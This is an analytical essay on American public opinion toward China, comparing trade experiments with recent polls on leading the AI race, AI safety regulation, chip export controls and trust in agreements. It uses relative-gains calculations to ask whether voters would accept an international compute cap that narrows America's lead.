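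Polls that ask separately about China's economic and military strength suggest that more Americans feared its economic strength. Park and Kinne cite a 2013 survey from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, in which 59 per cent of Americans were more concerned about China's economic strength and 28 per cent about its military strength. They also cite a Gallup poll from February 2022, in which 57 per cent called China's economic power a critical threat to American interests. China's armed forces have grown a great deal since 2013, but the figures from that year show that fear of China's economic rise did not depend on the public being preoccupied with its weapons.

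Nguyen and colleagues, citing the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Nikhil Gaikwad, think that Americans and Chinese may go on supporting trade in general while becoming more sceptical of trade with each other, because each sees the other as a political competitor. Schweinberger and Sattler make a similar argument about governments in *Trade as a Foreign Policy Issue*. The Biden administration disagreed with the first Trump administration about almost everything else but kept its trade measures against China. To Schweinberger and Sattler, this suggests that China differs from European and other partners, and they point out that it is increasingly challenging American power.

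The continuity between presidents makes it less likely that the conflict came only from one president's opinions. It doesn't show that voters wanted the measures for security reasons, because a president may keep a tariff to avoid angering the industries it protects or to have something to offer in negotiations.

### Whether Americans think they are in decline

Nguyen and colleagues thought Americans were confident about their country's position in 2020 and 2021. If so, many no longer were by January 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that nearly two-thirds of Americans thought China already matched or exceeded the United States in global power and influence. More women (71 per cent) than men (58 per cent) thought so.

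Asked when China would surpass the United States, 47 per cent of Americans said that it already had or would within five years, and another 27 per cent thought that it would take longer. About three-quarters therefore believed that China had overtaken the United States or eventually would. Republicans and Democrats differed in degree, but the general view was that American power was waning.

Support for working with China rose, which suggests that belief in national decline is not enough to turn people against cooperation. In the 2025 poll by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, only 44 per cent preferred to limit the growth of China's power. The Council also found that Americans were less worried about China's rise as a threat than they had been, and less inclined to make limiting its influence a priority.

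The polls are consistent with the experiment, because a randomly assigned forecast can lower support for a trade agreement even while other events raise it for everyone. Prices, tariffs and dislike of Trump's policies may have pushed opinion towards cooperation between 2024 and 2025. But the polls show that other influences on American opinion can outweigh fear of decline. They also suggest that Americans can believe China is becoming stronger without regarding it as more dangerous. In the earlier example, a voter who no longer thinks a Chinese lead makes war more likely has a k of zero, however far ahead she expects China to be.

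The shift in beliefs also affects how well the 2020–21 results apply today. A forecast that China will overtake the United States would not be new to the 47 per cent who think it already has or soon will. If Nguyen and colleagues repeated their survey now, the group without a forecast would probably answer more like the group that read about decline, so the measured effect of that forecast would shrink. A forecast that the United States will pull ahead, which had almost no effect then, might now raise support because it would surprise many respondents.

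## What Americans say about leading China in AI

Some pollsters ask Americans whether the United States should lead China in AI, others ask what they would give up to keep the lead, and a few ask whether they trust China to keep an agreement. News reports often treat these as one question, but a voter who wants the United States to lead may also want safety rules that slow American companies down, and one who wants a worldwide limit on AI may expect China to break it.

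### How much Americans value the lead

In spring 2025 RAND, a policy research institute, asked 2,000 Americans to rate how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in developing and using AI, from 0 ("unimportant") to 10 ("critical to U.S. national interest"). According to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 37 per cent answered 10 and 72 per cent answered 6 or higher. Concern about China leading was similar, with 38 per cent rating it 10 and 72 per cent rating it 6 or higher. RAND concluded that Americans want winning the AI race to be a top national priority. The survey doesn't support that conclusion, because respondents didn't have to rank AI leadership against other goals.

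The figure is much lower in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Pew, a non-partisan polling organisation, surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026, and 43 per cent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. The difference between 72 and 43 per cent comes mostly from which answers are counted. Pew's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) reports that 22 per cent answered "extremely", 21 per cent "very", 34 per cent "somewhat", and 22 per cent "not too" or "not at all". Adding the "somewhat" group brings the total to 77 per cent. Because the two surveys used different scales, comparing them can't show whether Americans came to care less about the lead in that year.

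The share of Americans who call leading China important falls further when a survey offers a different set of answers. American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank that wants a complete ban on selling advanced AI chips to China, had YouGov survey 1,000 Americans from 1 to 5 May 2026. It asked how important it was to win the AI race with China, and included the answer that AI is not a race and "everyone benefits from technological progress". A quarter of respondents, and 35 per cent of Democrats, chose this answer, which is close to a statement of the absolute-gains view. Among all respondents, 32 per cent called winning very important and 18 per cent somewhat important. (American Compass's summary puts the combined figure at 54 per cent, but the answers in its chart add up to 50.) The extra option gave people who would have told Pew that leading was "somewhat important" an answer that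 suited them better.

In a CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September 2026, most thought the United States needs to develop AI to be competitive and must do so faster than China (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). From 24 to 28 September, the AP-NORC Center, a joint project of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, asked 2,140 adults how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. The respondents came from a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling. About eight in ten called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, about half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*).

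That last figure is close to Pew's 43 per cent, and both count only the top two answers. A little under half of Americans seem to care a great deal about leading, and another third seem to care somewhat.

Older people, men and Republicans care most about American leadership in AI. In Pew's survey, 56 per cent of people aged 65 and over called it extremely or very important, compared with 26 per cent of those under 30. The figure was 54 per cent among Republicans and people who lean Republican, and 34 per cent among Democrats and people who lean Democratic. The age gap is larger than the party gap, which is unusual for a question about rivalry with China. In the trade experiments, researchers mostly looked at party and nationalism.

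RAND also found that people who said they were more familiar with AI rated American leadership as more important, even after it adjusted for sex, education and age, but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND infers that many people want the United States to lead because they see AI as an opportunity, while the worry about China comes from a wider sense of competition with the country. In the terms of the trade experiments, the desire to lead is a wish for absolute gains, while the worry about China is at least partly about relative gains. The inference is plausible but rests on a correlation, and people more familiar with AI may also work in industries that profit from it.

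### What voters would give up

The 1990 poll on Japan asked whether people would give up growth to stay first. Most AI polls instead ask whether people would give up some of the lead, or some speed, in return for safety.

Gallup's version of the question gave a drawback for each option. Gallup surveyed American adults with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on technological competition. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that 80 per cent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly. Nine per cent wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer such rules, and 11 per cent were unsure. However, the question did not mention a Chinese lead, so respondents who assumed that the United States would stay ahead anyway could choose the rules without accepting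 the loss of that lead.

*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research, conducted from 3 to 7 April 2026. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even when the question raised the possibility of ceding the lead to China. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats or independents, but more of them wanted regulation than opposed it. An earlier Change Research survey of 2,299 voters, in March 2025, found a majority for stricter rules at home even if they made American companies less competitive. A majority in that survey also wanted to maintain America's lead and slow China's AI development.

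Less than a month before the April survey, another pollster got the opposite result. Scott Rasmussen's firm, RMG Research, asked 1,000 registered voters on 9 and 10 March 2026 to choose between limited regulation of AI companies and strict regulation that might let countries like China become the world leader. Limited regulation was the choice of 43 per cent and strict regulation of 33 per cent, while 23 per cent were not sure (Napolitan News, 2026). Opinion is unlikely to have reversed in four weeks. Rasmussen let voters say they were unsure, whereas Change Research made them choose, but that can't easily explain the difference, because about three-quarters of Rasmussen's undecided voters would have had to pick strict regulation for it to reach 50 per cent.

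A better explanation is that Rasmussen's question named a drawback for only one option. It said strict regulation might let China take the lead but gave no risk for limited regulation, and "limited" still leaves some rules in place. Other pollsters have tilted the question the other way. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara 2025) describes a Fox News survey of 1,001 registered voters, conducted from 12 to 15 December 2025, in which about eight in ten favoured a careful approach that manages risks and two in ten favoured rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. The question did not mention that a careful approach might mean losing the lead.

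The AI Policy Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns for more caution in AI development, has used similar choices. In June 2026 it surveyed 1,007 likely voters online. One question in its *AI Toplines* (2026) first mentioned the argument that government should help American companies "stay ahead of foreign competitors", then had respondents choose between a focus on AI opportunity and a focus on safety review. The safety option listed cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks and threats to infrastructure. The opportunity option did not repeat the point about foreign competitors.

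| Survey | Stated cost of caution | Stated cost of speed | Chose caution | Chose speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall (Gallup) | slower AI development | fewer safety and data-security rules | 80% | 9% |
| Balara (Fox News) | none | none | about 80% | about 20% |
| AI Policy Institute (June 2026) | none | no new review of dangerous models | 69% | 19% |
| Napolitan News (Rasmussen) | China may become the leader | none | 33% | 43% |

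The polls in the table also describe the policies differently, so the table can't isolate the effect of the stated downsides. But caution loses only in the one poll that gives a Chinese lead as a downside of caution and gives no downside for speed. Change Research's result shows that a majority can still favor caution when a question mentions a Chinese lead, if the rest of the question is different.

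Even a well-balanced question of this kind would not measure how much people mind a Chinese lead. Suppose strict rules benefit Americans by 3 units through greater safety and harm them by 1 through slower progress, while China gains 4 by pulling ahead. Then the American gain V is 2, China's gain W is 4, and Grieco's formula gives U = 2 − 2k. A voter accepts the rules if k, her sensitivity to the gap, is below 1, so she can care a good deal about China's lead and still accept them. A voter who sees no danger in AI gets no safety benefit, so her V is −1 and she rejects the rules even if k is zero. A majority for safety therefore suggests that many people see a serious danger, but it is weak evidence of whether they care about relative gains.

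### The alternative on offer and the sponsor

In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, support for a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's depended heavily on the alternative offered. The ban would last until research proved that such systems would be safe. When the alternative was no regulation, 63 per cent chose the ban and 17 per cent chose no regulation. When it was mandatory safety measures, 21 per cent chose the ban and 66 per cent chose the safety measures. The ban was described in almost the same way both times, so the 42-point difference in support for it comes from the alternative.

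This ban is the closest thing in these surveys to a strict limit on AI development. One result shows majority support for it, while the other shows support from one voter in five. Neither version of the question mentions other countries, so respondents had to guess whether China would stop too.

Some other evidence on wording is harder to interpret. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) presents eight questions on federal oversight, with support between 59 and 78 per cent, as a test of whether support holds when the framing changes. But the questions also describe different policies. The 59 per cent is for government testing of models for national security risks, and the 78 per cent is for mandatory standards when the alternative is no regulation. The range therefore reflects both people's views of each policy and their reactions to the wording.

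A sponsor can also shape the summary. According to one chart heading in the report, more than 65 per cent of Republicans support every oversight measure tested. In the full results, Republican support is 62 per cent for required reviews, 61 per cent for government-led standards and 49 per cent for shared international standards. The report also claims that the widest partisan gap in the study is 11 points, on export controls. But when respondents chose between the ban and no regulation, 73 per cent of Democrats and 56 per cent of Republicans chose the ban, a gap of 17 points. Both mistakes make the parties look closer than they were. Anyone can check this in the published tables.

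The sample is a smaller concern. The institute recruited people from online panels that anyone can join, so its stated margin of error of 4.2 points understates the uncertainty. In 2023 it paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions and got similar results.

The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations that wants limits on how AI companies use their members' work, also commissioned a survey. It found more support for safeguards on AI than for the view that America should lead China in technology (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*). Greater support for one goal doesn't necessarily mean people would choose it over the other.

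America's New Majority Project, which publishes polls with advice on how to use them politically, tested whether an argument about China would reduce support for limits on AI. At first, 66 per cent of respondents preferred policies that limit rapid AI development in the United States and 19 per cent preferred policies that allow it. After considering the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 50 per cent still preferred limits and 33 per cent wanted Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible. The project asked the same people twice and gave them only one side of the argument, so some may have changed their answer because they felt the pollster expected it. There was no control group that answered twice without reading about China, so the size of this effect is unknown. Even so, the 16-point drop is a useful rough guide to how much a strong argument about China can reduce support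 for limits.

### Keeping chips from China

The surveys agree more closely on AI chips. American Compass told respondents that the United States was far ahead of China in advanced chips and gave arguments for and against selling them to China. A second question offered a compromise of selling China chips a year or two behind the best. In the combined answers, 58 per cent wanted to ban all sales, 33 per cent would sell only the less advanced chips and 9 per cent would sell the most advanced. Half of Democrats and 67 per cent of Republicans wanted the full ban. The exception was people born between 1997 and 2006, of whom 39 per cent wanted a full ban and 49 per cent wanted the compromise.

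The AI Policy Institute found 64 per cent in favour of export controls on AI software and hardware for China, Russia and other adversaries, and 16 per cent against, after giving respondents one argument for each side. A week later it surveyed another 1,023 likely voters. According to its *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026), 64 per cent would restrict sales of advanced chips when national security requires it and 25 per cent would maximise exports. The phrase about national security explains part of that support, since few people would sell a chip that they have just read endangers the country. But American Compass still found a majority for a ban with a question that had no such phrase.

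Chip controls are the existing policy most like a compute ratio, because they limit how much computing power China can buy. Refusing to sell also denies China a benefit without inflicting a loss, and the football fans in Weisel and Böhm's study were more willing to deny a benefit than to inflict a loss. The survey questions didn't include a personal cost to respondents of refusing to sell, although American companies lose sales.

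American Compass also asked people who opposed at least some exports which argument for restrictions they found most compelling. The purest relative-gains argument on the list was that the United States is in a race for AI leadership and should build the biggest possible lead, since anything sold to China "helps them and hurts us". Among those who wanted a full ban, 17 per cent chose it, while 44 per cent chose the argument that AI is dangerous, especially in the hands of an authoritarian government, and 18 per cent chose the argument that China steals American companies' technology and then pushes them out. Those who chose other arguments may still care about the lead, since they could choose only one, and fear of what China would do with AI is the same reason realists give for worrying about a rival's gains.

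When American Compass asked about Chinese companies, 70 per cent of respondents said that the Communist Party controls both private firms and the military, so helping one can help the other. Yet 66 per cent wanted President Trump to seek a deal that would increase economic cooperation with China, and 12 per cent wanted him to separate the two economies further. Since 58 per cent wanted to ban all chip sales, at least 24 per cent wanted both the ban and more cooperation. These people seem to treat AI chips as a special case, so their views on trade may not apply to AI.

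### Wanting both a lead and a slowdown

In Gallup's survey, 79 per cent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80 per cent wanted to keep safety rules even if development slowed, so at least 59 per cent must have said both. In a September 2026 CBS News poll, most people thought the United States must develop AI faster than China but also wanted development to slow down. Very few wanted to stop it completely.

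*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026) reports that 64 per cent of adults in the AP-NORC poll thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, while 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. Among Democrats, 76 per cent said it was developing too quickly, as did 54 per cent of Republicans. Slightly under half of the same sample gave high importance to competing with China. That is more than the 36 per cent who did not say "too quickly", so some of those who thought AI was developing too quickly must also have given high importance to competing with China.

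Wanting a slower AI race is compatible with wanting America to lead it, though some of these people may hold inconsistent views or may not have thought about the two questions together. A country can slow down and stay ahead if the others slow down too, or if its lead is large enough. In the earlier example, with 100 units of compute in the United States and 20 in China, halving both leaves the ratio at 5 to 1, which could satisfy a voter who wants both a slower race and an American lead. Pollsters who ask whether AI is going too fast, or whether America should slow down, don't say what China would be doing in the meantime, so respondents can assume whatever suits them.

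People can also value a lead over China but care more about something else. The AP-NORC answers suggest this, since about eight in ten respondents gave high importance to human control and slightly under half gave it to competition with China. Someone who cares about both can call a lead important in one question and give it up in the next. Swartz reads the Change Research surveys this way, and the same explanation fits people who dislike a deal that benefits China more but still accept it.

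Beliefs about the present matter too. Someone who thinks that China is already ahead does not lose a lead by accepting stricter rules.

### Who is ahead

In a Pew survey, 36 per cent of respondents said China was more advanced than the United States in developing AI, 12 per cent said the United States was more advanced, 18 per cent said the two were about equal, and 33 per cent were not sure. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to name the United States, by 17 per cent to 9, but in both parties more people named China than the United States.

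Public First, a British polling firm, asked people in 15 countries a similar question and got a very different answer from Americans. Wilkins reports in *Consensus Grows That China Is Crushing the United States at AI* that 51 per cent of Americans thought the United States was leading, 24 per cent thought China was, and 25 per cent didn't know. These shares add up to 100, leaving no one in a middle category like Pew's "about equally advanced".

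Public First's poll had no middle option, which explains part of the gap between 12 and 51 per cent. If all of Pew's 18 per cent who saw the countries as equal had chosen the United States, the American share would be 30 per cent. Public First also had 8 points fewer undecided respondents, and counting them for the United States would bring its share to 38. The difference in answer options can't explain the remaining 13 points. Removing a middle option makes people more likely to choose one of the countries, so it should raise China's share or leave it unchanged, but China's share was 12 points lower in the Public First poll than in Pew's.

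The surveys must have differed in some other way. Public First, by Wilkins's account, asked about capability and innovation, while Pew asked who was more advanced "when it comes to developing" AI. The word "innovation" may make Americans think of ChatGPT and Silicon Valley. The samples also differed, and earlier questions in either survey may have brought a particular country to mind. The published wording is not enough to choose between these explanations.

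Other surveys' results are closer to Pew's. Gallup found that 12 per cent of Americans thought the United States was moving ahead of other countries in AI, 34 per cent thought it was keeping pace, 22 per cent thought it was falling behind and 32 per cent were unsure. A 2018 survey asked each respondent to rate the AI research of only one of the two countries. Of those asked about the United States, 46 per cent rated its research above average or best in the world, compared with 52 per cent of those asked about China. I would trust the general picture from Pew and Gallup more than the 51 per cent, and conclude that few Americans are confident their country has the lead that Finke assumes.

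### Messages about an arms race

The 2018 ratings come from one of the few experiments on AI and China, which Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It predates ChatGPT, and GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* is best read as history. All respondents read that the United States and China were investing billions in AI for weapons, surveillance and propaganda. The control group read nothing more. Three other groups each read a short news article:

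- a National Security Council official who urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China
- Elon Musk, who warned that the race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war
- Stephen Hawking, who gave a similar warning and appealed to the good of all people

Everyone then rated two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers, "even if doing so requires giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages".

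The second statement comes closer than most later polls to measuring whether Americans would accept a smaller lead in return for safety. On average, respondents weakly agreed with both statements, and their two answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). Among people who supported cooperation, 29 per cent also wanted more military investment. The second statement did not specify which advantages the United States would give up, and its examples of cooperation were joint research and common safety standards, neither of which limits what a country may build.

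Of the three articles, only Musk's warning had a clear effect. It lowered agreement with military investment by 27 per cent but did not detectably raise support for cooperation. This result deserves some caution because it was the only significant one among six tests, covering three articles and two statements. Hawking's article carried much the same warning and had no such effect. The nationalist article had no clear effect either, perhaps because everyone had already read in the opening text that a race was under way.

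### Agreements and trust in the rival

In the June 2026 survey by the AI Policy Institute, 55 per cent of respondents supported shared safety standards for the most advanced AI, "similar to international agreements on nuclear technology or aviation safety", and 26 per cent opposed them. Republicans supported them by 49 to 33. Respondents read an argument for the policy that mentioned coordination with allies, and an argument against it that adversaries like China might carry on without restrictions. So a majority supported an agreement that, as described, China would probably stay out of.

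In a May 2026 Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, 51 per cent said the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49 per cent said it should act independently (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate and six in ten Republicans wanted to act alone, a much wider partisan gap than in the AI Policy Institute's survey. "Acting independently" is an attractive option for people who would hesitate to say they oppose safety standards.

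Americans also seem to care which countries take part. When Gallup asked how the United States should develop AI, 42 per cent preferred working with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19 per cent with a small group of the closest allies and 14 per cent alone, and none of these answers includes a rival.

An older question from the AI Policy Institute did cover every country. TIME reported that in the institute's poll of 1,040 Americans in late June 2024, 50 per cent wanted the United States to use its advantage to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and testing requirements, while 23 per cent wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. The first option would limit both countries, but the United States would use its advantage to enforce the limit. Respondents could have chosen it because they wanted less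 dangerous AI or because they wanted America in charge.

America's New Majority Project found that 74 per cent of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with international agreements to limit AI, including 82 per cent of Republicans and 66 per cent of Democrats. Only 4 per cent trusted it a great deal. In the 2018 GovAI survey, respondents on average put the chance that the United States and China could cooperate at 48 per cent for making AI systems act on human values, and at 40 per cent for preventing surveillance that violates civil liberties.

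Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, compared parallel surveys in the United States and China on whom people trust to govern AI. Respondents in both countries trusted their own government most and the rival's least, with the European Union, technology firms and research institutes in between. Americans can rank Washington first and still have little faith in it. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, and 31 per cent approved of Trump's handling of it.

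People who saw AI as good for society and who supported international cooperation reported more trust in everyone, including the rival. Li suggests that stressing shared benefits might narrow the gap, but the surveys can't show whether it would, since people may support cooperation because they already trust China more.

With distrust this common, opposition to an AI agreement in a poll is weak evidence of worry about relative gains. To separate distrust from that worry, a pollster would have to tell respondents that China has agreed to limits too and that inspectors can check compliance, then vary how much computing power each side may use. A search in October 2026 found no survey that gives respondents a ratio of American to Chinese compute or tells them that China would also stop. One may exist, but the well-known polls ask Americans about their own country slowing down without specifying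 what China would do.

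## From trade experiments to a compute cap that favours China

Without a survey on unequal caps, the expectation that Americans would reject one that favours China rests on the trade experiments, and it takes three premises to get from those experiments to a cap:

1. Many Americans oppose deals from which China gains more than the United States.
2. They would see a compute cap as such a deal.
3. Their dislike of it would outweigh what they expect the cap to give them.

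If any of these is false, the trade experiments give no reason to expect Americans to reject the cap. Americans might still reject it for another reason, such as expecting China to cheat.

### Whether Americans still mind when China gains more

In the experiments, a larger Chinese gain reduced support for a trade deal but did not turn Americans against it on average. When Yeung and Quek told people that China would gain significantly more from a deal, the share of supporters was about 11 points lower, but the average answer was still mildly favourable. Only Republicans leaned slightly against the deal. A similar drop would leave a compute cap that starts with 55 per cent support without a majority, while one that starts with 75 per cent would still have about 64.

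The experiments are also old. Yeung and Quek surveyed people in August 2018, and Nguyen and colleagues did so in the winter of 2020–21. A majority of Americans has since come to favour cooperation with China. In the Chicago Council's survey of July 2026, 57 per cent of respondents wanted friendly cooperation and engagement, while 40 per cent wanted to limit the growth of China's power, compared with 53 and 44 per cent a year earlier (Kafura 2026, *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing*).

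These polls look like a reason to doubt that Americans still mind Chinese gains. But opinion of China fell steeply after 2018 and has only partly recovered:

| Measure | Around the 2018 experiment | Lowest point | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable view of China (Pew) | 38% (spring 2018) | 14% (2023) | 27% (March) |
| Prefer cooperation to limiting China's power (Chicago Council) | 68% (2019) | 40% (2024) | 57% (July) |

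Yeung and Quek cite the 38 per cent figure, and The Business Times' *Are Americans really warming to China?* gives Pew's later figures. The 68 per cent figure comes from 최 (2026), *'중국 10년전보다 더 존중받아', 미국인 57% 대중관계개선 필요*, a Korean news report on the Council's survey.

Americans seem to have liked China more when Yeung and Quek ran their experiment than they do now. Pew has since replaced telephone interviews with an online panel, and people may admit dislike more readily without an interviewer, so the true fall since 2018 may be smaller than 11 points. But the experiment's respondents objected to larger Chinese gains at a time when about two-thirds of the public wanted friendly cooperation, so a majority of 57 per cent is weak evidence that the objection has disappeared.

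The warming matters more for Nguyen and colleagues' results, because they surveyed people when opinion of China was much colder. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of China have warmed in recent years* (2026) reports that the average rating of China, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 28 in 2021 to 37 in September 2026, while the share who rated China below 50 fell from 68 to 54 per cent. Americans who read today that China will overtake them would probably rate a trade agreement with China above the 0.1 average that Nguyen and colleagues recorded. The part of the drop in support that came from the name "China" has probably shrunk too, though nobody has repeated the experiment.

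The Council's question also doesn't mention how the two countries would divide the benefits of cooperation. Many people choose a mix of cooperation and competition when a poll offers one. In 2024 the Chicago Council on Global Affairs offered a third answer, cooperating with China when appropriate and limiting its growth when appropriate, and 55 per cent chose it, including majorities in both parties. A year later 60 per cent favoured a similar mixture, according to the Council's *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do*.

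A poll for Third Way, a centre-left think tank, also supports this. In *Americans Want to Outperform China, Not Fight It*, Sagatelova and Guha (2026) report that 69 per cent of 1,000 registered voters wanted the government to work with China where interests align instead of trying to stop it at every turn. They add that voters want the United States to prevail on its core interests. Someone with these views could easily favour talks about AI and still object to terms that put China ahead.

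Whether warmer opinion of China extends to AI may also depend on why it warmed. According to the Korean report, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs could not tell whether Americans had come to think better of China or were reacting against President Trump's policies. The Business Times attributes the warming to fatigue with the costs of confrontation. If that is right, the change may not carry over to AI, because shoppers feel the cost of a tariff but not the cost of keeping a lead in computing power. Support for banning sales of sensitive technology to China has indeed stayed far above support for cutting trade, but the Council's *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* shows Democratic support for the ban falling from 78 to 56 per cent between 2024 and 2025.

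Republicans reacted most strongly in 2018, but they have since divided. Among Republicans who identify with the MAGA movement, 63 per cent want to limit China's power, while 57 per cent of other Republicans want cooperation. The share of Republicans who give China a rating of zero has fallen from 37 per cent in 2021 to 19 per cent. The group most likely to reject a deal because China gains more may therefore be smaller than it was a few years ago. The age of the experiments makes the size of the effect uncertain, and the level of support even more uncertain, but it gives little reason to doubt that the effect exists.

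### Whether a cap would look like a gain for China

In Yeung and Quek's trade deal, citizens of both countries became better off, but China received more. A compute cap restrains both countries, and China may gain only in the sense that it gives up less. None of the trade experiments tested a deal in which both sides give something up for a shared benefit. Whether a respondent sees a cap as a win-win policy or an American loss depends on whether she thinks first of the shared safety benefit or of the limits on American chips.

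If a respondent thinks of the chips the United States would give up under a cap, the closest experiment may be Mutz and Kim's, in which policies that eliminated American jobs were very unpopular whatever the trading partner received. A cap that people see as a loss could fail to win support for the same reason, even if nobody compares the United States with China.

How a cap is described will affect which comparison people make. An opponent could talk about cancelled data centres and lost jobs while a supporter talks about the danger, and both could be describing the same agreement accurately.

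Most people don't know what a given amount of computing power can do, so they are unlikely to study the allowances. Mutz and Kim's respondents hardly reacted to numbers of jobs, which are much easier to picture than numbers of chips. Voters may instead judge a cap by whether their country is rising or falling, a shortcut that Nguyen and colleagues describe. The claim "America's lead falls by three-quarters" fits that shortcut well, and it is true of the 40-to-20 cap, which shrinks the lead from 80 units to 20.

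But a gain is always relative to something, which psychologists call a reference point. In prospect theory, the best-known account of reference points, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to that point and weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. A cap has at least three plausible reference points. One is today's compute, which the invented example put at 100 units for the United States and 20 for China. Another is the compute people expect without a cap, say 100 and 80 if China catches up. A third is equality, regardless of what either country had before.

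The table shows by how many units each cap appears to favour China. For the first two reference points, this is how much more the United States gives up than China does. When the reference point is equality, it is China's lead under the cap, and a negative number means the United States leads.

| Cap (US–China) | Judged against today (100–20) | Judged against the expected future (100–80) | Judged against equality |
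|---|---|---|---|
| 40–20, the gap narrows | 60 | 0 | −20 |
| 20–20, parity | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| 30–40, China leads | 90 | 30 | 10 |

The 40-to-20 cap can heavily favour China, favour neither country or favour the United States, depending on the comparison. It cuts American compute by 60 per cent and Chinese compute by 75 per cent from their expected future levels, so a supporter could also say that China makes the larger sacrifice.

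The person who best fits the averages in the trade experiments dislikes falling behind but gets little satisfaction from a bigger lead. Her view of a cap depends heavily on what she compares. If she compares the two countries' allowances, neither the 40-to-20 cap nor parity puts hers behind, so she objects only to the cap that lets China lead. If she starts from today's ratio, her country loses ground to China under all three caps.

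The forecasts that Nguyen and colleagues used don't show which comparison she would make. In every version with a declining United States, the other country eventually overtook it, so nobody read about an American lead that shrinks but lasts.

Expecting China to catch up made Americans warier of a trade agreement, and it might make them warier of any agreement with China. But it could also raise support for a cap, although that is a guess. The United States would be giving up a lead that it expects to lose, and a cap might stop China's rise at 40 to 20, whereas a trade deal does nothing to stop it.

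Some Americans already think the United States has lost its lead, as the Pew poll on AI showed. Someone who thinks both countries have 60 units of compute would see a cap of 20 units each as an equal sacrifice. She might change her mind once the cap made the news, because opponents would point out how much more the United States was giving up.

Beliefs about military strength are different. The Chicago Council found in 2025 that 53 per cent of Americans thought the United States was the stronger military power, 34 per cent thought the two were about equal, and 11 per cent named China. If people come to see computing power as a weapon, more of them may assume that their country is ahead and has something to lose.

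Fairness doesn't settle the matter either, because Americans could call two very different caps "equal treatment". Brutger and Rathbun's respondents judged a tariff deal fairest when both countries made equal cuts. Halving both countries' compute, to 50 units and 10, would keep today's ratio of 5 to 1, while equal allowances of 20 units would require the United States to give up 80 units and China none. In the Council's 2025 survey, 66 per cent of respondents, including 63 per cent of Republicans, supported lowering tariffs on Chinese goods if China reduced the trade imbalance in return. People in both parties accept an exchange of concessions with China, so a cap that visibly requires China to give something up has a better chance of public support than one that doesn't.

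The inference from trade is weakest in assuming that people would see a cap as a gain for China. A pollster could test this by describing the same cap to three randomly assigned groups, to the first as a cut from today's compute, to the second as a cut from expected compute, and to the third only by its allowances.

### Whether safety would outweigh the lost lead

A person who thinks the cap favours China may still accept it if she expects enough in return, mostly safety, which both countries would share. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states that can each pause or race to build superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost all economically relevant work. Only the winner gets the advantage of winning, while a loss of control harms both states. Pausing becomes each state's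 own best choice once the expected harm is large enough compared with that advantage. The model has no term for disliking a rival's gain, so a state minds losing the race only because losing makes it worse off.

The same division into a shared payoff and a contested one works with Grieco's formula, U = V − k(W − V), where k is the sensitivity to the gap. In an invented example, a cap makes each country safer by 12 units of welfare, and every 10 units of compute are worth 1 unit of welfare to the country that has them. Compared with today, the 40-to-20 cap lowers the United States' welfare from compute by 6 and leaves China's unchanged, so the American payoff V is 12 − 6 = 6 and the Chinese payoff W is 12. The gap is 6. The shared safety gain cancels out of the gap but counts in full towards V.

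A person accepts a cap if its score is above zero, the score for having no cap:

| Cap (US–China) | American gain V | Chinese gain W | Gap | Score | Accepts if k is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–20 | 12 − 6 = 6 | 12 | 6 | 6 − 6k | 1 |
| 20–20 | 12 − 8 = 4 | 12 | 8 | 4 − 8k | 0.5 |
| 30–40 | 12 − 7 = 5 | 12 + 2 = 14 | 9 | 5 − 9k | 0.56 |

Someone with k = 0.4 accepts all three caps, although she dislikes the gap in each. Someone with k = 0.8 accepts only the 40-to-20 cap. The formula scores the cap that puts China ahead slightly higher than parity, because that cap leaves Americans with 10 more units of compute and the formula gives no extra weight to coming first, although many people do. If the person with k = 0.4 loses another 2 points when America falls to second place, her score for the 30-to-40 cap drops from 1.4 to −0.6, and she refuses it.

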